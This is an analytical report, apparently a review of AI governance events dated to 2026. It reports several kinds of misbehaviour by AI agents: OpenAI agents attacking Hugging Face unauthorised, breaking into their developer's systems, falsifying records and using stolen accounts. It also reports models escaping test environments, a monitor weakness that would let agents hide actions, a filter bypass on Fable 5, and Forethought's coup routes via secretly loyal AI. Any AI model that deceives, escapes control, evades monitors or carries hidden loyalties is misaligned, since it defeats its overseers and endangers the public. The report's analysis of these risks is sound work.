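Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attacker's actions with leading hosted AI models. This meant sending the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

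The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) credits GLM 5.2 with helping to detect the attack as well as analyze it. Hugging Face's disclosure credits GLM 5.2 only with the later analysis and does not name the model that helped detect the attack.

The safeguards on hosted models therefore obstructed Hugging Face but not the attacker, because OpenAI had turned off its own safeguards for the test. GLM 5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests, which is worrying if the user is a criminal, but Hugging Face needed a model that refuses little.

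Using downloaded weights also let Hugging Face analyse the logs, which contained stolen credentials, without sending them to another company. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models for security work. Such programmes can prevent blocked requests, at least for defenders who join before an emergency, but defenders would still have to send any secrets in their logs to the company hosting the model.

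This is good evidence that a defender can need a capable model that no outside company can block, and that an open-weight model can be strong enough for the job. It doesn't show how often this happens. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and powerful computers, but a small hospital under attack may have neither, and a large model would be little help if the hospital couldn't run it. Hugging Face also estimated that it could have done the analysis without AI, only more slowly.

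One case also can't settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, a question that became more widely disputed that month. Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models, advised defenders to have a model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

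Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed unauthorised actions by their AI systems in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the incidents at Anthropic and Meta as smaller than OpenAI's.

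These disclosures make it hard to blame the Hugging Face attack on one unusually careless company. Containing a model that is good at hacking while testing how good it is seems to be difficult for everyone who tries. But the number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of its safety, because companies that look harder find more. Counts of reported misuse have the same problem.

METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would examine which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. It would be far more useful than a count of incidents because it could show whether the cause was a badly configured test or a tendency learned in training, which is harder to correct.

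### Who was told, and when

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role on the day it discovered it, and told the public the next day. This was quick, but it came eight weeks after OpenAI staff first noticed something wrong, and the discovery was partly luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found they had already been cancelled.

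The full extent of the problem emerged much later. On 28 July OpenAI said it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's accounts on public services, including four accounts connected with the Hugging Face attack. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of these incidents may have been trivial, but the early reassurance was premature. Australia was among those notified late, in its case about its Medicare portal, and late notice delays any search for damage.

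Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US Congress, made a strong argument for a national duty to report this kind of incident. His complaint that reporting was still voluntary is too broad, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But that law covers a narrow list of events and doesn't ensure that every victim is told promptly.

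### The pauses

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI had to stop again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This time the company paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal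 tests.

Both companies deserve credit for pausing, since they had earlier weakened their promises to do so. Shelving a finished model is the most convincing of these steps, because OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. The August pause is less impressive in hindsight, because another model got out within weeks of the restart. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and outsiders had little chance to check.

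### The outside reviews

The July review gave outsiders unusually good access to raw evidence. Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report except the basic terms of the review. Wijk and colleagues said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, except where they noted it.

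The researchers spent only six days on the premises and had to rely on an AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reading. The model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified as experiments. The researchers saw only small, obvious forgeries but could not rule out subtler ones. Their counts of agents and messages are probably sound because they rest on large sets of cross-checked records, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

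The review also left out some of the most important issues: the earlier warnings, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research's chief executive, told the New York Times, in the article republished by The Indian Express, that the break-in at OpenAI was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging the incident's seriousness. He has a point, because an agent that controls its developer's computers may be able to interfere with the people trying to stop it.

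A later pilot review supports that concern. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside assessors the same kind of access as employees. In November the company named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the terms fall short of that promise. OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for several reasons, including to protect intellectual property. Transluce will have access only to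 models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article cites come from the published terms.

Apollo will at least have four months inside the company, compared with six days for the July review. The extra time should let its researchers read more of the evidence themselves, though they will still see only what OpenAI decides to show them.

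## Mythos and Astra: the strongest capabilities kept for chosen users

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model it considered too good at hacking to give to everyone without restrictions. Both companies let selected organisations use these abilities first, mainly to find and repair flaws in important software. Because both models were hosted, two private companies decided who could use the best tools for defending computer systems.

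### Who got Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it learned.

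On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and that in most cases a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the total was about 200 and that Anthropic declined to name the new partners. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access.

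A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, with filters that pass some requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. The unfiltered version, Mythos 5, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. By November both had reached version 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic was by then selling the model to anyone but restricting what it would do for most customers.

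Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Mythos 5.2 is also cheaper, starting at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words), whereas Mythos Preview cost $25 once the free credits ran out. Vetting is probably now a bigger obstacle than price for most teams.

### Who got Astra's hacking abilities

In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its safety framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

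OpenAI offered Astra to ordinary customers with strict limits on hacking, and gave a small group of testers access to its full abilities. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that these testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies from OpenAI's existing programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

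That programme, Daybreak, has a tier called Blue for defensive work and a tier called Red for authorised attacks that test a system's defences. Membership does not guarantee access to a much less restricted model. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version of OpenAI's previous model, answered 95% of advanced hacking requests. The Blue version answered 2%, and the public version answered 1.5%. OpenAI may have set different limits for Astra.

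On 5 November, OpenAI began widening access to Astra's hacking abilities with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. OpenAI started with selected Red customers and planned to admit all approved Red customers over the following weeks.

| | Mythos Preview | Astra's full hacking abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the users | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Main criterion | An attack on the user's software could harm very many people | The user protects critical infrastructure |
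| How many at first | 11 named partners and more than 40 others | A small group |
| Whom the company identified | The 11 launch partners | The US government, but no companies |
| Wider access | About 150 more organisations after eight weeks | More security teams after nine weeks, through GPT-6 Cyber |

### The case for a head start

A model that finds a flaw in a program can help someone fix it or break in. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get users to install it. Both companies therefore argue that defenders should have the strongest models first. OpenAI said in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it wanted to equip trusted defenders before attackers could use such AI on a large scale.

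The evidence that the models are dangerous is fairly strong, although most of it comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Maintainers have fixed both, so outsiders can examine them. For flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. When it later reveals the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

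OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate test led by experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a single file.

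Astra's refusals alone would not have made these abilities safe to sell to everyone. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and monitors accounts, but a persistent attacker would have a reasonable chance of getting some help.

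Restricting access also has weaknesses, since criminals have used stolen API keys to pose as legitimate customers. OpenAI has tried to prevent this with GPT-6 Cyber. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that requests to the model must by default come from approved networks, so a stolen key alone should not be enough to use it.

The value of the head start depends on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find. By June the organisations with Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, and Anthropic said the main difficulty was now checking, reporting and fixing them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives figures for the company's own work on open-source software: 1,885 possible flaws, 661 repairs written and 458 accepted by maintainers. Some of the findings without repairs may not be real flaws, but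 repair still appears to be much slower than discovery. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

Restricting Mythos Preview in April was probably right, because a general release would have let attackers search for the same flaws before anyone had begun to fix them. The case for keeping these capabilities restricted will weaken once attackers can download a similarly capable model.

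### Who may defend themselves

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies had a commercial reason to want the model, because they could use it to find flaws that competitors missed. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the launch partners, so Anthropic's choice may have given them an advantage over rivals.

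Anthropic and OpenAI also profit from these programmes. Forlini reported that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. Three of Anthropic's launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell access to its models through their cloud services. Any sensible list of companies that maintain important software would include all three, so their selection doesn't show favouritism. But outsiders don't know who most of the chosen organisations are, so they can't judge the less obvious choices.

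Organisations without access still benefit when a partner repairs shared software. A repair to Linux protects everyone who installs the update, but it doesn't fix a program that only one hospital uses. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. In June, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, at most one for every thousand that Anthropic thought would need such tools.

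Some defenders complain that they would be safer if everyone had access to the restricted models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that security researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July and turned to an open model, but a weaker open model may miss flaws that Mythos or Astra would find.

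Both companies have tried to help organisations with little money. OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, and local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers can register their interest. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. These offers make access fairer, but the companies still decide who receives it. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best suited to run this work, but in November it was still vetting applicants through its own programmes.

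### How AI could replace a usurper's accomplices

Leaving someone out of a security programme is much less serious than taking over a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that concentrated control of more advanced AI could make such a takeover possible. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and that can do physical work through robots.

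Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. This check often fails, as it did in the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. But mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove this protection.

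A leader could replace people with AI workers that obey only the leader. Suppose an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies what they should do when the two conflict. The head of state could then order the robots to seize parliament, and they might obey. The leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Afterwards, AI workers could replace strikers and even the leader's human allies.

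AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on when they built their successors, and an army might eventually buy robots controlled by one of them. The robots would behave normally until he ordered them to act. Only he would have to know about the plan, whereas a human conspiracy on this scale would need many engineers and officers, any of whom could expose it.

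A few executives or officials could also keep the strongest AI for themselves. They could use it to design weapons, hack into military robots or plan a political takeover, without recruiting human experts who might report them. Other people would have no comparable AI to detect the plot or defend against it. Exclusive access would make the other routes easier, because the plotters could ask their AI how to insert a hidden loyalty or persuade an army to buy obedient robots.

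### What has evidence behind it

| Route | What has evidence behind it | What is still argument |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one leader | Small forces have carried out successful coups | Armies will replace enough soldiers with AI, and the AI will obey illegal orders |
| Hidden loyalties | Researchers have trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them | A loyalty could pass through several generations of models and escape an army's checks |
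| Exclusive access | Companies already restrict their strongest hacking abilities | A few people could gain a lead that nobody else could counter |

Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that all three routes required AI much more advanced than any that existed. It also acknowledged that the deception that researchers had trained into models was basic and easy to discover, and that secretly building a loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult. The experiments therefore show that hidden goals are possible, but not that someone could use them to take over an army.

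Mythos and Astra support Forethought's prediction that companies would keep advanced hacking abilities from the public for safety reasons. They don't show that a few people have exclusive access, because hundreds of organisations had Mythos, within five months OpenAI had a model it rated Critical, and open-weight models were less than a year behind. It is harder to know whether executives can use versions with fewer restrictions than any customer gets.

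The hidden-loyalty route requires five things to happen. A company has to have AI that can do research without people, its chief executive has to order the loyalty, auditors have to miss it, an army has to buy the resulting system, and the army's tests have to miss the loyalty too. If each step had an independent 50% chance, an invented figure, the chance of all five would be about 3%.

But the steps are not independent. If one company were far ahead, the army would have fewer suppliers, and auditors would have weaker tools than the company they were checking. If this raised the chance of each step to 80%, the chance of all five would be about 33%. Forethought also considers the danger significantly greater with only one leading developer. Its argument is therefore much more convincing if one company or government pulls far ahead than if there are several close competitors.

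The argument also depends on robots, because plotters will still need many people to cooperate until robots can run power stations, repair data centres and fight.

### Would open release prevent a takeover?

Open release would do the most to reduce exclusive access. If the strongest models were open, journalists, courts and opposition parties could use them to look for signs of a plot, and no company could cut them off. Researchers could also search the published weights for hidden loyalties. But Forethought says auditors need the training data as well, and ideally the training code, which developers of open-weight models usually withhold.

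People also need computing power to use a model. If a company can run a million copies and an opposition party can afford only a hundred, the company has 10,000 times as many AI workers, even though both have the same weights. Cost already matters for ordinary security work. According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's search for flaws in Linux with GPT-6 Cyber cost $1.2 million. Few volunteer groups could pay for a similar search, even if they had the weights.

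Some advocates of openness recognise this. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) proposes a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions access to the strongest models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. This would do more to spread power than publishing weights alone, but somebody would have to pay for it and decide who could use the computers.

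Open models are also months behind the best closed ones, which leaves outsiders fairly close at the current pace of progress. But if AI took over AI research and made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old pace. A company planning to seize power would also have no reason to publish its best model, so voluntary openness would fail when it was most needed.

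People trying to seize power can use open models too. A head of state who wanted an obedient AI workforce could download a strong model and train it to follow orders. The developer would be unable to notice or refuse, as it might if it hosted the model itself.

The forum post *Mythos and AI enabled coups* argues that once open models have hacking abilities like those of Mythos, fewer people will be needed to disrupt a country's infrastructure at a moment that helps a coup. Open release could therefore make it harder for the leading company to seize power but easier for smaller groups to create a crisis.

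### Remedies short of open release

Forethought recommends different levels of access for different abilities. It says the public should usually have tools for strategy and general intellectual work, because these are mostly beneficial and would be dangerous if only one person had them. People who protect critical systems should get hacking tools first, with several independent parties monitoring their use. Several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons, and employees and auditors should have access to AI that does AI research.

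Anthropic and OpenAI already follow some of this advice. They sell their models' general abilities to the public and gave the hacking abilities to selected defenders first. But they monitor those users themselves, and their selection criteria concern infrastructure. To protect against a coup, they would also have to give opposition politicians, auditors and other independent institutions access to any advanced abilities they withheld from the public. Another weakness of vetted access is that a company can withdraw it, or a government can order the company to.

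Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, its training data and the code used to train it. The assessors OpenAI named in November will have much narrower access. Companies can also put different teams in charge of different stages of training, have several people review each code change, and record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights. The fingerprint shows whether someone has changed the model later, but not whether it already had a hidden loyalty. These measures would work well against a dishonest employee, but less well against a chief executive who could overrule the security staff.

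Rules on government use are the most direct protection against an obedient AI army. Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy from several independent developers. An army could put each small group of robots under a different human officer, so that a general would still need many people to cooperate. This would make the army slower and perhaps less effective, so governments might abandon the rule in a war. The rule is still more dependable than training robots to refuse illegal orders, since most of the OpenAI agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face although nobody had authorised it.

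A leader with enough support could repeal these rules, dismiss the auditors and cancel vetted access, but couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded. This is a good reason to want fairly strong open models even if the strongest remain closed. Courts, reporters and opposition parties would still have a capable model if a company or government cut off their access to the closed ones, as long as they had computers to run it on.

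## Claude Fable 5: a government order takes a model offline

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its newest model, Claude Fable 5, for every customer worldwide after receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department. The company had released the model three days earlier. Anthropic restored it after nearly three weeks, with stricter filters and a set of promises to the government. Earlier that year the government had punished Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on military use of Claude.

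### The letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted organisations. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that the White House phoned Anthropic at about 1 pm on 12 June and demanded that it disable both models within roughly 90 minutes. The formal letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world. US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export too, so the order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. It took effect immediately. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut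 off everyone, including Americans. Anthropic had good reason to be cautious, because the letter threatened prosecution, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's reporting, says he cited only laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. His letter was what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence without issuing a public rule. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

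On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

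### What Amazon's researchers found

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had little to gain from a ban. eWeek says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. The National Security Agency then examined it and concluded that users could remove the safeguards.

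Anthropic gave a much milder account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities this way, and in one case wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could do it.

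Anthropic sets its filters to block many harmless requests as well as harmful ones. This leaves a safety margin, so someone who gets past a filter may still obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic said Amazon's researchers had bypassed the filters only within this margin. A "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of attacks, would be far more serious, and the company said nobody had found one for Fable 5.

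Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. If its tests are right, Amazon's method would score very low for what it adds. But it would probably score high for ease, because asking a model to fix code takes no special skill. Anthropic had kept the first Mythos model from the public, so officials who saw such a simple request get past the filters on its successor could reasonably wonder what else might get through.

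David Sacks, one of President Trump's technology advisers, claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had played down the problem and refused to fix it. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company later trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department had issued its order because of a weakness in the old safeguards, but Anthropic says that the department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

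The order also didn't fit the problem very well. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. The reported weakness was in Fable 5's filters, yet the order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that Anthropic had chosen for defensive work. Congress has never given Lutnick's department a general power to suspend an unsafe model, so he probably used export controls because they were the fastest tool he had.

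### Why one letter was enough

Anthropic kept Fable 5's weights private. Customers used the model through its own services or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are subject to American law. The government therefore had to persuade or threaten only one company, and within hours nobody outside Anthropic could use the model.

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so most customers could switch to one of them. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that software which automatically adopts the newest model could fail, even at a business with only American staff. Few businesses can have depended on a three-day-old model. The same order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year could have done far more damage.

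*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, describes complaints that after its return Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and was more restrictive about coding. Anthropic acknowledged that it would pass some routine programming tasks to Opus 4.8.

Customers abroad had the least influence over these events. A European company would have lost access to the model even if it had chosen its supplier carefully, paid its bills and obeyed every rule. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

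If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the letter three days later would have come too late, because people would already have had their own copies. US export rules also generally exempt software that its maker has already made public. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as those aimed at encryption in the 1990s, had mostly failed.

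The letter also could not restrict Kimi K2.7, because its developer is Chinese. If Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, as Anthropic says, the order did almost nothing to keep this ability from foreign attackers. The order would have been much more useful if the bypass had exposed something only Mythos could do, because Anthropic could then have repaired the filters before anyone regained access.

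### The Pentagon's opposite demand

The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

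The Pentagon wanted to replace these terms with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law before AI made it possible to learn so much about so many people.

Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and it had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract. Government lawyers had relied on the claim that the company had a back door into the deployed system, but they later dropped that claim. The Pentagon therefore had much more control over its copy of Claude than Fable 5's customers had over theirs.

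On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply-chain risk", which lets the government shut a company out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

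Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws.

The Pentagon has a serious argument. Soldiers need to know that their tools will work, and in a democracy the elected government should decide what the armed forces may do within the law. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated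 to defence.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded its powers under the first law. She found that officials didn't behave as if they feared sabotage. They kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic right after the ban, and they were still discussing work with Mythos when she ruled.

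On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the label under the second law, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

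The majority's reading is awkward for AI safety. Trained refusals are among the most common safeguards, and under this reading a developer's largest customer may see the developer as a security risk for using them.

For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, while Lin's ruling against the other measures still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed similar rulings before. As of 20 November the court had not decided.

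| | Pentagon dispute | June export order |
|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | Fewer limits on military use | Stronger filters against hacking |
| Who lost access | At first, all federal agencies; now the Pentagon and its contractors' defence work | Every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Written reasons | A four-page memo, finished after two of the three measures | None in the letter, apart from the laws it cited |
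| Court rulings | One for Anthropic, one for the Pentagon | None before the order ended |
| Status | Label in force under one law | Lifted, but the government can reimpose it |

### Public safety or unchecked power

Safety advocates have long wanted governments to be able to stop a dangerous release, and the June order can be read as a government doing so. The government had a report from credible researchers and, reportedly, a check by its own experts. Anthropic improved its filters and had the model back online in under three weeks. The company also says governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Girnus argued that Anthropic should not have been surprised, because it had advertised its product like a weapon and "eventually a government takes you at your word."

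The other reading is that a few officials switched off a tool used around the world without giving a reason or letting Anthropic respond. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. The order also gave the government more influence over later releases. On 2 June Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government new models before release. Four weeks later, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick described his department's work with Anthropic as an effort "to analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Companies may find such requests hard to refuse after seeing a competitor lose its best model.

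The evidence partly supports both explanations. The government had a plausible reason to investigate, and the stricter filters suggest that officials cared about the bypass as well as about disciplining Anthropic. But an outsider couldn't tell from the letter whether the order was a justified emergency measure or a pretext. The Pentagon dispute makes it harder to give the government the benefit of the doubt, because officials there used national security powers to push for weaker safeguards.

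### A process that would tell them apart

Anthropic called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could let the government suspend a model immediately, but only for a few days. To extend the suspension, officials would have to give the developer written reasons, including a finding by technical experts that the model posed a serious danger that other available models did not. A judge would then quickly review the finding, in private if it contained secrets. The same standard would apply to every developer.

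In June this would have forced an answer to the main factual dispute. The suspension would have survived review if the NSA had evidence that the bypass exposed abilities unique to Mythos, and would have lapsed within days if Kimi K2.7 could do the same things. Officials could still have acted before anyone was hurt.

Existing law falls well short of this. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. It is also unclear whether the June order was a proper use of export controls. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a provider has "exported" anything when a person abroad sends a model a prompt and gets a reply, but the weights stay where they are. No court settled the question before Lutnick lifted the order.

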